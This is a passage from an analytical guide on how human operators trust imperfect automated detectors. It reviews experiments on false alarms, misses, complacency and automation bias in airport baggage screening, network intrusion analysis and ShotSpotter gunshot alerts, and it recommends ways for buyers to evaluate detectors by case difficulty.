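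Better equipment will help less than its specifications suggest. CASRA expects computed tomography scanners, which build a three-dimensional image, to bring false-alarm rates below 5%. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the PPV at a checkpoint would still be only 14% to 25%, even counting the test items.

### Network analysts who had to answer every alarm

Analysts who guard computer networks work with even less reliable alarms than screeners do. As many as 99% of the alarms from an intrusion detection system can be false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* tested how this affects the people who sort the alarms, using 52 volunteers from computing mailing lists, security courses and the information security office at a US university. The volunteers played junior analysts and decided whether to escalate each alarm to a senior colleague.

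Every alarm reported that one user had logged in from two distant cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, in less time than anyone could travel between them. The cause might be a stolen password, or the user might have a mobile device or a virtual private network, which can disguise the user's location. The volunteers could consult a playbook with travel times, a level of concern for each city and advice on judging the evidence. One group saw 25 true alarms and 25 false ones, a PPV of 50%. The other saw 7 true alarms and 43 false ones, a PPV of 14%. Nobody told either group the proportions or whether their answers were right.

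The median volunteer escalated 83% of the true alarms in the first group and 86% in the second, so those figures show no sign of a cry-wolf effect. The second group took longer, with a median of 18.8 minutes compared with 13.4, and only 33% of the alarms they escalated were true, compared with 80% in the first group.

The last result arises mostly because the second set had fewer true alarms and more false ones. An analyst who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones will escalate 20 true and 5 false alarms from the first set, so 80% of the escalated alarms are true. With the same judgement, the analyst will escalate about 6 true and 9 false alarms from the second set, and the share drops to 39%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that false alarms made people worse at recognising attacks, but it does show that they took up time. On average, the first group spent about 43 seconds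 for each true alarm it escalated, and the second group spent four minutes.

These volunteers kept responding at a PPV of 14%, while professional screeners ignored half the true alarms on bare explosives at a PPV of 30%. The volunteers may have kept responding because they had to answer every alarm, could take as long as they liked, and had a playbook that gave them a good way to check. One of them reported escalating many more alarms than seemed necessary, so that no threat would slip through.

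The experiment may also have been too small to detect a real cry-wolf effect. Each person saw only seven true alarms, so missing one lowered their hit rate by 14 percentage points. The mean hit rate did fall, from 0.78 to 0.69. The paper cites a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people got worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, and the effect appeared when 99% of the emails were harmless. A network whose alarms are 99% false is closer to that experiment than to this one.

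### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses, so a buyer needs to know which error operators cope with better. Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance suggests a model in which false alarms lower only compliance and misses lower only reliance. If this model is right, an operator whose detector never misses can ignore the scene until an alarm sounds, however many false alarms there are.

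The drone experiment partly fits this model. Pilots whose alarm missed 3 of the 10 failures still looked at the gauges within about four seconds when it sounded, as quickly as pilots with the perfect alarm. While it was silent, however, they watched the gauges 19% of the time, compared with 6% for pilots with the perfect alarm, and so had less time for the ground search. The results for pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms fit less well. Their alarm announced nearly every failure, yet they watched the gauges 11% of the time, almost as much as pilots with no alarm (13%). Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms had made these pilots distrust the whole system.

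Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They had 32 students steer a drifting cursor with a joystick while watching a gauge and reporting when it left its permitted range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials, and reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. One group had a perfect detector. A second group had a detector that caught all 40 failures but raised false alarms in 32 of the 40 harmless trials. A third group had one that never gave a false alarm but missed 32 failures. A fourth group had no detector.

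Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone detector raised an alarm, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect detector. Students with the false-alarm-prone detector took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students without a detector needed to notice a failure. The false-alarm group was also worse at telling failures from harmless trials, with a d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for students with the miss-prone detector and 3.03 for students without a detector.

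More surprisingly, students whose detector was prone to false alarms steered worse even in the seconds before any alarm sounded. Their detector never missed, so they could safely have ignored the gauge and concentrated on steering. Their steering error was 243, compared with about 100 to 130 for students with a perfect detector or none. The researchers concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, and so do more damage than misses.

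I would not carry that conclusion straight over to a checkpoint. 

The detector sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students could expect an alarm within seconds and had good reason to start reading the gauge early. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that the students then responded more slowly, and a head start should not slow them down. A baggage detector that stays silent for 80% or more of bags gives screeners much less reason to prepare for an alarm. The two groups with faulty detectors also did not differ significantly in steering errors, so the evidence that false alarms are worse comes mainly from the gauge task.

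Wickens and Colcombe made nearly the opposite recommendation in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). Student pilots did a steering task while a detector warned them of aircraft on a collision course. The detector made equal numbers of false alarms and misses for twelve pilots, and four false alarms for every miss for another twelve. The second group steered better, with an average error of 245 compared with 274, and was better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89. False alarms slowed the pilots by about a second in some conditions, but an aircraft's path becomes clearer with time, so waiting may have helped them judge it.

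Wickens and Colcombe thought this supported a low threshold, though they could not fully explain such a large gain in d′. The detector's own d′ was only slightly higher in the second experiment. Since each group of pilots used only one setting, some of the gain may also reflect differences between the groups.

The PPV helps reconcile the two results. In Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment, 70% of alarms were true, compared with 56% for Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone detector. Both figures are far above those in security screening, because about half of the cases in each experiment were targets. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their advice to systems where the PPV is well below 50%.

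How much a detector's misses distract operators also depends on their other duties. In these experiments, a detector that missed a lot made people watch a display they could otherwise have ignored. Screeners have to inspect every image for guns and knives anyway, so a miss-prone explosives detector would take less of their attention from other work. Its misses would still let explosives through, particularly bare explosives, which screeners seldom recognise unaided.

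### When better alarms do not bring more responses

A higher PPV does not guarantee that people will use the alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe showed 48 drivers short clips of real traffic, half of which contained a hazard. Drivers pressed a key as soon as they saw a hazard. A warning sound was right in 80% of the clips for one group and 50%, no better than chance, for the other, and the PPVs were also 80% and 50%. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with a warning than without, and a statistical test favoured the conclusion that the warnings had no effect.

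The same sound had helped in an earlier experiment with 46 other drivers, where it was missing from 20% of the clips but never gave a false alarm. This suggests that false alarms were the cause, but every clip in the earlier experiment contained a hazard, and drivers only had to say which side it was on. Either difference could have made the warning more useful.

Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate only a certain number of false alarms in a session, whatever proportion of the alarms are false. Even their more reliable system gave 20 false alarms, while several simulator studies that found a benefit from imperfect warnings had 8 or fewer. If they are right, a buyer should estimate the number of false alarms per shift as well as the PPV. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce 50 false alarms in a shift of 1,000 bags. No experiment has yet established whether such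 a limit exists or what it is.

A simpler explanation is that the drivers did not need the warnings. They located about 93% of hazards correctly, had nothing else to do, and heard each true warning only as the hazard was becoming visible. They lost little by ignoring the sound, so it is hard to call this disuse. A driver who was tired or talking to a passenger might have benefited from the same warnings. Before blaming false alarms for low compliance, an evaluator should therefore check how well operators do without the detector under working conditions.

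### Gunshot sensors in New York

New York's police use ShotSpotter, a network of more than 2,000 microphones used to detect gunfire. Company staff review each suspected gunshot and alert the police if they think it was gunfire. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) found that officers confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts in the months it sampled. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, found that 47 were something else, such as firecrackers, and could not tell whether the other 771 were shootings. They spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

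The PPV could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if every unsettled alert was false, to 95%, if every one was triggered by real gunfire that left no evidence. The police objected that later investigation may confirm more shootings, but they keep no record of how often it does. They also value the alerts for bringing officers to the scene sooner. The auditors calculated that officers arrived 1 minute 38 seconds faster after an alert than after an emergency call about outdoor gunfire. ShotSpotter contends that the audit focused on the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reports.

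The contract's own metric is certainly a strange one. It requires a score of at least 90%, calculated as

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed or wrongly dismissed)

The company's score counts every alert as a success, including false ones. In February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and failed to report 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to 90% without detecting any more gunshots. If a fifth of the 105 alerts were confirmed shootings, as was the case citywide that July, the system reported only 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or about 41%.

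In 2025, New York City Comptroller Brad Lander refused to register a renewal of the ShotSpotter contract. His reasons were procedural, but he also complained that the contract gave the company no incentive to reduce false positives (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025).

The police sent officers to all 940 alerts, so by the usual measure compliance was 100%. When operators have to respond, a cry-wolf effect is more likely to appear as slower arrivals or less careful searches, and a citywide average could hide it. The department already records how long officers take to reach each alert. It could compare those times between precincts with high and low confirmation rates, and check whether they lengthen after several alerts in a row where officers found nothing.

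## Finding the detector errors that operators will think obvious

Operators judge a detector's error partly by whether they would have made it themselves, so they can trust two detectors with the same error rate very differently. Police officers who answer a gunshot alert and find firecrackers may excuse the error, since they could have made the same mistake. They would probably be less patient if the sound had been a church bell, even though each event counts as one false alarm.

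The invented figures below are for 100 bags that contain targets. A screener working alone finds nearly all the targets in 60 of the bags and fewer than a third of those in the other 40.

| | Easy targets found (of 60) | Hard targets found (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 57 | 12 | 69 |
| Erratic detector | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Humanlike detector | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The erratic detector misses a fifth of the targets in each group, including 12 that almost any screener would have spotted. The humanlike detector misses only targets that people also find hard. Both have a hit rate of 0.80, so a buyer comparing hit rates would see no difference. Most screeners would probably trust the humanlike one more, even though the erratic one could help them find more targets.

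### Distrust that spreads from easy cases to hard ones

In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Humans Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested how people react to obvious errors. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first study, the aid missed targets on easy trials for one group and on difficult trials for the other. The group whose aid missed targets on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials.

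One group's aid missed targets only on easy trials, so that group had little reason to disagree with it on difficult ones. The other group's aid did miss difficult targets, yet that group went along with it more on difficult trials. Distrust also lowered the first group's own threshold, and the first group performed worse overall.

The second study also varied the type of error. For some participants the aid erred only on difficult trials, and for others it also erred on easy ones, either by missing targets or by raising false alarms. Easy errors again reduced trust and agreement on difficult trials, and misses reduced them about as much as false alarms did. The lower threshold for reporting a target makes sense after easy misses, since people who think an aid overlooks targets won't trust it when it reports none. It is harder to explain after easy false alarms, which should have made people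 more reluctant to report a target.

A recent experiment on generative AI did not find the same effect on use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

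Participants in that experiment could pay for the tool or keep their money, but they couldn't earn the reward by drawing the diagram themselves, whereas a screener who distrusts an alarm can rely on their own reading of the image. The tool's failures also followed a simple pattern, which may have made it easier to predict. Easy errors did reduce how useful participants expected AI to be, even though the bids hardly changed. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five easy errors also led to lower bids than five hard ones. The result therefore doesn't contradict Madhavan and colleagues' finding for detection tasks, but it suggests that an easy error matters less when people can't use their own judgement instead.

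### Why an easy error costs so much trust

People often expect machines to be nearly perfect. In another experiment with the camouflaged soldiers, Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that they would get imperfect help, either from a computer routine or from the previous participant. Participants expected the computer to make about 14 errors in 200 slides and the person to make about 46. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments with the same kind of slides. Participants at first considered the aid reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids.

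Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people abandon a better algorithm after seeing it err. In their first study, 361 participants used admissions data to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes with smaller errors. Each participant first saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, 15 of their own, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay.

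Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among participants who had seen no results. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

Unrealistic expectations were common in these studies too. In a later study, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Those with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. But high expectations don't fully explain participants' choices. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it make errors chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

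Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated the model as better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes, so an obvious mistake would contradict one of the strengths that people expect a machine to have. However, the study didn't compare obvious errors with understandable ones, and its task was to predict how well students would do, which nobody could tell at a glance.

In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, which seems to contradict algorithm aversion. The two findings are compatible if people start with high confidence in algorithms and lose it when they see errors. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants who hadn't seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in human forecasts.

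Operators are also more likely to notice easy errors, because they can recognise a miss only by finding the target themselves. In the example above, both detectors miss 20 targets. The erratic detector misses 12 easy targets and 8 hard ones, and the screener notices about 11 of the easy misses and 2 or 3 of the hard ones. The humanlike detector misses 20 hard targets, and the screener notices only 6. The erratic detector therefore appears to miss more than twice as many targets, even to a screener with no prejudice against machines.

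*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) provides some evidence for this explanation from a different task, in which people judged written reasoning by AI models, some of it containing planted errors. Participants who noticed an error reported much lower trust than those who missed it, whose trust stayed close to the level for flawless reasoning. But people who notice errors may have been more sceptical to begin with.

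### Confidence in one's own judgement

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are at doing the task by hand, and that they tend to overestimate their own reliability. This comparison is least favourable to the detector in easy cases, because the operator is sure of the answer.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen before. On each trial they gave an answer, received an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust in the aid. Changes in trust depended on how the aid's performance compared with their own and on whether their final answer was correct.

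People can keep trusting their own judgment over an aid's despite strong evidence that the aid is better. In one set of experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, participants judged each slide before they saw the aid's answer. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own decisions or the aid's. Among those told that the aid had performed far better than they had, 81% still chose their own decisions. Some participants thought it was only fair for their reward to depend on their own work. Feedback after each slide, at the end of the session or both reduced this disuse, so stubbornness alone does not explain it.

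People may also ignore an aid that makes no errors. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that people trusted their own judgement more than an AI's advice, even when the advice was perfect. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They found high disuse of both, which suggests that the problem is not always a dislike of machines. Removing a detector's obvious errors may therefore do little to reduce disuse among operators who overrate their own judgement.

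Job experience may add to this. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, tested people on a simulated agricultural vehicle with an imperfect collision warning. Those who had operated real agricultural vehicles were less likely to rely on the alarms. Their lower reliance could be due to overconfidence or greater skill.

### How long the damage lasts

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. One wrong diagnosis at the start sharply reduced trust. After 15 correct diagnoses, trust was still lower than in a group whose aid had not yet failed. Behaviour changed less than trust ratings did. The students who had seen the failure checked 97% of the information needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92% in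 the other group.

Dzindolet and colleagues review an older experiment in which people running a simulated juice plant rarely switched between automatic and manual control during a session, even after the equipment failed. So even if an obvious error lowers operators' trust ratings, they may keep working much as before.

Sanchez found that the more recent a system's errors were, the lower people rated its reliability and their trust in it. A buyer who asks screeners about a detector right after an obvious false alarm will therefore probably hear a lower opinion than one who asks a week later.

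### When an easy error does predict hard ones

Operators who distrust a detector after it gets an easy case wrong are making an inference that usually works when judging people. A trainee who overlooks a large pistol in plain view will probably overlook a small one behind a laptop, because both tasks depend on the same eyesight and knowledge.

The inference can also be right for a detector. Suppose one detector in ten is faulty. A sound detector misses 1% of easy targets and 20% of hard ones, while a faulty one misses 30% and 50%. A single missed easy target raises the chance that the detector is faulty from 10% to 77%, while a single missed hard target raises it only to 22%. An operator is therefore right to react more strongly to the easy miss.

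Now suppose the detector measures something people can't see, such as the density of a material, so that targets that are hard for the operator to spot are no harder for the detector. A working detector misses 20% of all targets and a faulty one misses 50%. A miss then raises the chance that the detector is faulty to 22%, whether the target was easy or hard for the operator, even though missing an easy one looks worse.

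People tend to assume the first kind of detector. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used mathematics tasks on which ChatGPT's performance was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its performance, and this mistake could persist even after they had seen many results. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes a survey that collected nearly 19,000 examples of people predicting, from one answer, whether a person or a language model would get a related question right. Participants predicted this well for people but much worse for language models. They also changed their beliefs about a model more after wrong answers than after right ones.

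Whether a baggage detector's error on an easy case predicts errors on hard ones depends on the cause. A dirty sensor or a bad software update is likely to affect hard cases too. If the detector missed a pistol because its training images never showed one from above, the error predicts more misses of pistols seen from above but is little evidence about how well it detects explosives. Operators would then have reason to search more carefully for pistols, but not to dismiss the next explosives alarm. A buyer with several identical detectors can check whether those that miss more easy targets also miss more hard ones. If they don't, operators should not treat an easy miss as a warning about hard cases.

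### Why the detector with obvious errors can help more

The erratic detector in the example finds many targets that the screener would miss, and the screener finds most of the easy targets that the detector misses. Suppose the screener stops 5% of harmless bags and each detector marks 10% of them. A bag goes to secondary search if the screener stops it or the detector marks it. Suppose also that the screener's errors and the detector's are independent within each group of bags.

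| | Targets found (of 100) | Harmless bags searched | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 69 | 5% | 2.14 |
| Screener with humanlike detector | 86 | 14.5% | 2.14 |
| Screener with erratic detector | 94 | 14.5% | 2.60 |

With the humanlike detector, the pair finds more targets only because it searches more bags, and its d′ is the same as the screener's alone. With the erratic detector, the pair finds eight more targets for the same number of needless searches.

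The same reasoning applies to two people, or to a person and an AI system. *It's Not a Tumor*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, showed that averaging the estimates of two people who worked separately could improve detection of a target in a briefly shown image. Anthis and colleagues argue that if an AI system knows and recalls the same facts as its user, the pair may do no better on a knowledge test than either would alone.

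For this to work, the screener has to accept the erratic detector's alarms, including those on targets the screener can't see. If obvious errors lead the screener to dismiss half of those alarms, the pair finds 81 targets, fewer than the 86 found with a fully trusted humanlike detector. The pair finds more than that only if the screener accepts at least 69% of the erratic detector's true alarms on targets the screener did not spot. That rate would be hard to reach, given that the airport screeners Huegli and colleagues tested ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Dismissing alarms would also reduce needless searches, so a full comparison would have to count those as well as the targets found.

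### How to find, report and deal with obvious errors

Before the trial, some operators should inspect the test images without the detector. The set should include both harmless images and images with targets, since a false alarm on a shoe can look as foolish as a missed gun. The tester should record whether each operator got the image right, then reveal the answer and ask how obvious it was. Operators' hit rate shows where they need help, while their ratings predict which detector errors will reduce trust. Operators may rate images as easier than they were, because a target is easier to see once someone has pointed it out. However, operators in service often learn of a miss in the same way, when someone shows them the target.

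The tester can then sort the images into bands by the share of operators who judge them correctly, such as at least 90%, 50% to 90%, and less than 50%. For each band, the report should give the detector's hit rate for targets and its false-alarm rate for harmless images. Each band needs enough images, because a detector that misses none of 50 easy targets could still have a true miss rate of about 6% for such targets.

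*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of AI-generated images presented as legal evidence, found that people recognised 93% of the fakes from one image generator, Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro. The average across the six generators with reported figures, about 65%, describes few of them well. If a detector missed a fake from Qwen-Image-Plus, most users would notice and wonder what else it missed. A detector that caught fakes from Gemini-3-Pro would help with images on which people were close to guessing, but users often couldn't tell that it was right.

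The results also varied by subject. For pictures of damaged electronics, people accepted 43.1% of the fakes and rejected 31.2% of the real images, while they tended to be too suspicious of pictures of receipts. A buyer should therefore ask for the detector's errors by type of case as well as by difficulty. It is also easier to warn users about "receipts" than about "images in the easy band".

The developer should fix the easy errors first, provided the detector doesn't get worse on hard cases. In the baggage example, retraining the erratic detector to perform like the humanlike one would remove every obvious miss and leave the hit rate at 0.80, but the operator and detector together could then find eight fewer targets. The buyer should ask for results in every band before and after the change. A second algorithm for the easily recognised items might avoid this trade-off, although it would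 add false alarms.

When an easy error can't be removed, operators need to know why it happens. In their 2003 experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why the aid might err increased both trust in the aid and reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted. An explanation can therefore turn disuse into misuse. Screeners who are told that a detector misses knives seen end-on may forgive those misses, but the explanation would be just as true of a detector that missed 50% of all other knives as of one that missed 5%. Operators should therefore also see the detector's hit and false-alarm rates for each band, alongside their own.

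Giving operators some control may also help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. However, screeners who can dismiss any alarm already have more control than that.

A buyer can test an explanation by giving it to two groups of operators, one with the real detector and one with a version made worse on hard cases. If compliance on hard cases rises equally in both groups, the explanation has made operators more trusting without helping them tell a good detector from a bad one.

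## Finding where operators will trust the detector too much

Explaining a detector's errors can make operators trust it more than it deserves, and over-trust is harder to notice than ignored alarms. A supervisor can count the alarms that screeners dismiss. But a screener who only glances at unmarked bags clears almost all the same bags as one who searches them carefully. Their decisions differ only when the detector has missed a target, which may not happen for months. A buyer therefore has to work out in advance where operators are likely to stop checking.

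### Complacency and automation bias

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) finds three elements in most definitions of complacency: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less than they should, and performs worse as a result. Automation bias, which is following the machine's cue instead of searching, can cause both omission and commission errors. The two overlap. For example, a screener who clears an unmarked bag at a glance has both checked too little to notice if the detector failed and relied on its cue.

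Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated complacency in a 1993 flight simulation experiment, in which participants had to steer, manage fuel and monitor an automated system that looked after the engines. Participants were worst at noticing the system's failures when its reliability was high and constant. When monitoring the system was their only task, its reliability made no difference to how well they noticed failures.

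In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias by the way people divide their attention. Operators with several tasks, whether experts or novices, attend mostly to the ones they have to do by hand and less to the one the machine is handling. This usually does no harm, but they may notice a failure late or not at all.

Eye-tracking studies support this account. Merritt and colleagues report that operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that would have revealed them. Two groups of researchers tried moving that part to the centre, but it didn't help. Putting information in view evidently doesn't ensure that operators check it, so an airport can't assume that screeners have searched an unmarked image just because it was in front of them.

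Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online about their attitudes to monitoring automation and how often they would check it in imagined situations. People who thought monitoring was more important said they would check more often, with a correlation of 0.42. But people under pressure may not do what they predicted, so their answers are a poor basis for choosing screeners.

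### Why reliability, rare targets and other duties make it worse

A more reliable detector gives operators fewer chances to learn that it fails. The table shows how often a screener who sees 1,000 bags per shift would get a bag containing a target the detector missed.

| Detector's hit rate | Target in 1 bag in 50 | Target in 1 bag in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5 per shift | 1 every 40 shifts |
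| 0.95 | 1 per shift | 1 every 200 shifts |

The screener would not notice all of these misses, and could easily work for a year with the better detector without noticing one. Less reliable automation keeps people more alert, but in one study that Merritt and colleagues review, people still detected fewer problems with unreliable automation than when they did the whole task by hand.

Even without a detector, people are worse at searching when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert found in 2010 that people who seldom see a target demand more evidence before reporting one and give up the search sooner. The first change is partly a sensible response to the base rate. Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2.12 and treats a miss and a needless search as equally bad. Using the best threshold, the screener would find 86% of targets if half of all bags contained one, but only 51% if one bag in ten did. At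 a checkpoint, the threshold should stay low because a missed bomb is far worse than a needless search, but screeners experience needless searches every day and may never experience a missed bomb.

Airports try to counteract this with threat image projection and covert tests, which raise the share of images with a target to about 2% to 4%. A detector partly undoes the effect because it marks most of the bags that contain explosives, leaving few among the unmarked bags, where the screener has to find them without its help. Suppose one bag in 50 contains an explosive. If the detector has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.09, one unmarked bag in 180 contains an explosive. If a better detector raises the hit rate to 0.95 with the same false-alarm rate, only one in 890 does.

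Other duties add to the problem by competing for attention. Screeners must also look for guns and knives, often within 15 seconds per image. The attention account predicts that they will spend that time on guns and knives and leave the explosives to the detector. However, the effect may be weaker than in the flight simulation, where the engine display was separate from the other tasks, because any explosive in a bag is in the same image that the screener searches for guns and knives.

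### Screeners who trusted the detector too little and too much

Passengers at most airports must take laptops out of their bags because electronics hide other objects in an X-ray image. European rules let airports with sufficiently advanced explosives detectors drop this requirement, which speeds up the queue. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested whether screeners could still find bombs when electronics stayed in the bag.

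The researchers tested 100 certified screeners and analysed the results of 98. Each screener judged 384 images, 48 of which contained a bomb, a gun or a knife, always built into a notebook computer or another electronic device such as a speakerphone or kettle. One group worked without a detector and saw the devices in separate trays. The other two groups, 64 screeners in total, worked with a detector. One of these groups saw the devices in separate trays and the other saw them inside bags. The detector drew frames around 12 of the 16 bombs and around objects in 34 harmless images. Screeners knew its hit and false-alarm rates and had practised with it, but received no feedback during the test.

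| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms ignored | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Unmarked bombs missed | 60% | 82% |
| Bombs found, out of 16 | 8.6 | 6.2 |

The last row follows from the first and third. In both groups, the screener and detector together found fewer bombs than the 12 the detector had marked. Screeners missed more bombs by ignoring alarms than by clearing unmarked images. With devices in bags, they missed an average of 6.5 by ignoring alarms and 3.3 by clearing unmarked images.

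The detector's PPV was 26%, since 12 of its 46 alarms were true. Huegli and colleagues report its overall accuracy as 90% in one place and 83% in another. Their counts support 90%, since the detector was right on 346 of 384 images: it marked 12 bombs and correctly left 334 other images unmarked. The 83% figure is the average of its success rates on images with bombs (75%) and without them (91%), which would equal its overall accuracy only if half the images had contained bombs.

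The detector barely distinguished devices with bombs from harmless ones, which neither accuracy figure shows. All 34 false alarms came from the 48 harmless images that contained an electronic device, so the detector marked 71% of the harmless devices and 75% of those with bombs. If a screener saw a device and could rule out a gun or knife, the chance of a bomb was 25% before considering the detector. A frame raised that to 26%, and the lack of a frame lowered it to 22%. The screeners had heard only that the false-alarm rate was 9%, so they had good reason to think the detector more informative than it was.

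This weakens the argument that screeners who ignored frames were ignoring good advice. Screeners accepted true alarms four to six times as often as false ones, and they must have done so mostly by looking at the image. It also complicates the researchers' view that relying on the detector when it marks nothing "seems rational". They point out that most unmarked images contained no bomb, and only 4 of 338 did. But among the 18 unmarked images that contained an electronic device and no gun or knife, 4 had a bomb. Trusting the detector was therefore reasonable in general, but not for electronic devices, the one kind of object that could hide a bomb. An airport would not see such a high proportion, since nearly all passengers' laptops are harmless, but it should still ask for the detector's hit and false-alarm rates on electronics separately.

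The figures of 60% and 82% also overstate how much harm the detector did, because some screeners would have missed those bombs without it. The group without a detector found fewer bombs than the 8.6 in the second column, so they missed at least nearly half of them. Missing 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays may therefore be only a little worse than working without a detector. No group screened devices in bags without a detector, so nobody knows how many of the 82% the screeners would have found if they had not relied on it. Each group also saw only four unmarked bombs, two in notebooks and two in other devices, and those four may have been unusually hard to see.

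Huegli and colleagues attribute the difference between trays and bags to difficulty. In their account, screeners who can't judge for themselves whether an alarm is true dismiss more true alarms, and those who can't see what the detector missed accept the lack of an alarm. Most of the results would also fit a simpler explanation, that cluttered images merely made screeners more reluctant to report a target. This would increase both failures without any change in what screeners thought of the detector. When the devices were in bags, screeners did stop fewer images with bombs and fewer harmless ones, with or without a frame. But a general reluctance would not explain why they found knives slightly more often in bags than in trays. Screeners' ratings of trust in the detector did not correlate significantly with either compliance or reliance.

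### Alarms that mark the wrong object

An explosives detector can also make a screener miss a target that the detector was not designed to find. It may draw a frame around a block of cheese while a knife lies elsewhere in the bag, which researchers call a miscue. The screener may then examine the cheese, correctly decide that it is harmless, and clear the bag.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 professional screeners and analyzed data from 99 of them. Each screener saw 534 images, including 64 with bombs, 32 with guns and 32 with knives. In every group, the detector marked 48 of the bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms. For one group, all 32 were false alarms on harmless images. For a second, all 32 were miscues, half on images with guns and half on images with knives. The third group had 16 of each.

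Both groups with miscues found fewer knives than the group without them, a difference of about 8 percentage points. The results for guns, which are easier to recognise, were less consistent. The group with only miscues showed no significant drop in the number of guns found, but the group with both kinds of error found fewer guns than the group with only ordinary false alarms.

The loss on images with a miscue was probably larger than the 8-point average. In the group with only miscues, half of the knife images had one. If the screeners searched the other half as well as usual, the loss on the images with miscues was about 16 points. In the mixed group, only a quarter of the knife images had a miscue, so a similar average loss would mean about 32 points on each of those images. Alternatively, the mixture of errors may have made screeners search all the images less well. Huegli and colleagues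 suggest that screeners who saw only miscues learned that a wrong frame meant there was another item to find, whereas those in the mixed group could not draw that conclusion.

Screeners may miss targets after a miscue because they feel finished once they have checked the frame. Radiologists and students in earlier studies also missed targets when an aid marked the wrong place. But if screeners were stopping early, the groups with miscues should have responded faster, and they didn't. Screeners may instead have spent so long on the frame that they had less time for the rest of the bag. Huegli and colleagues note that eye tracking could distinguish these explanations. They also expect miscues to do more harm in actual screening, where targets are much rarer than the 24% in their experiment.

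The researchers argue that these screeners were not complacent, because they accepted far more true alarms than wrong ones, and those who saw only miscues were especially good at rejecting them. They also reason that nobody could become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms were correct. These results are good evidence that screeners did not accept alarms blindly, but weaker evidence about complacency, which concerns what operators fail to check. A screener can study every frame critically and still neglect the rest of the image, and the missed knives suggest that some did.

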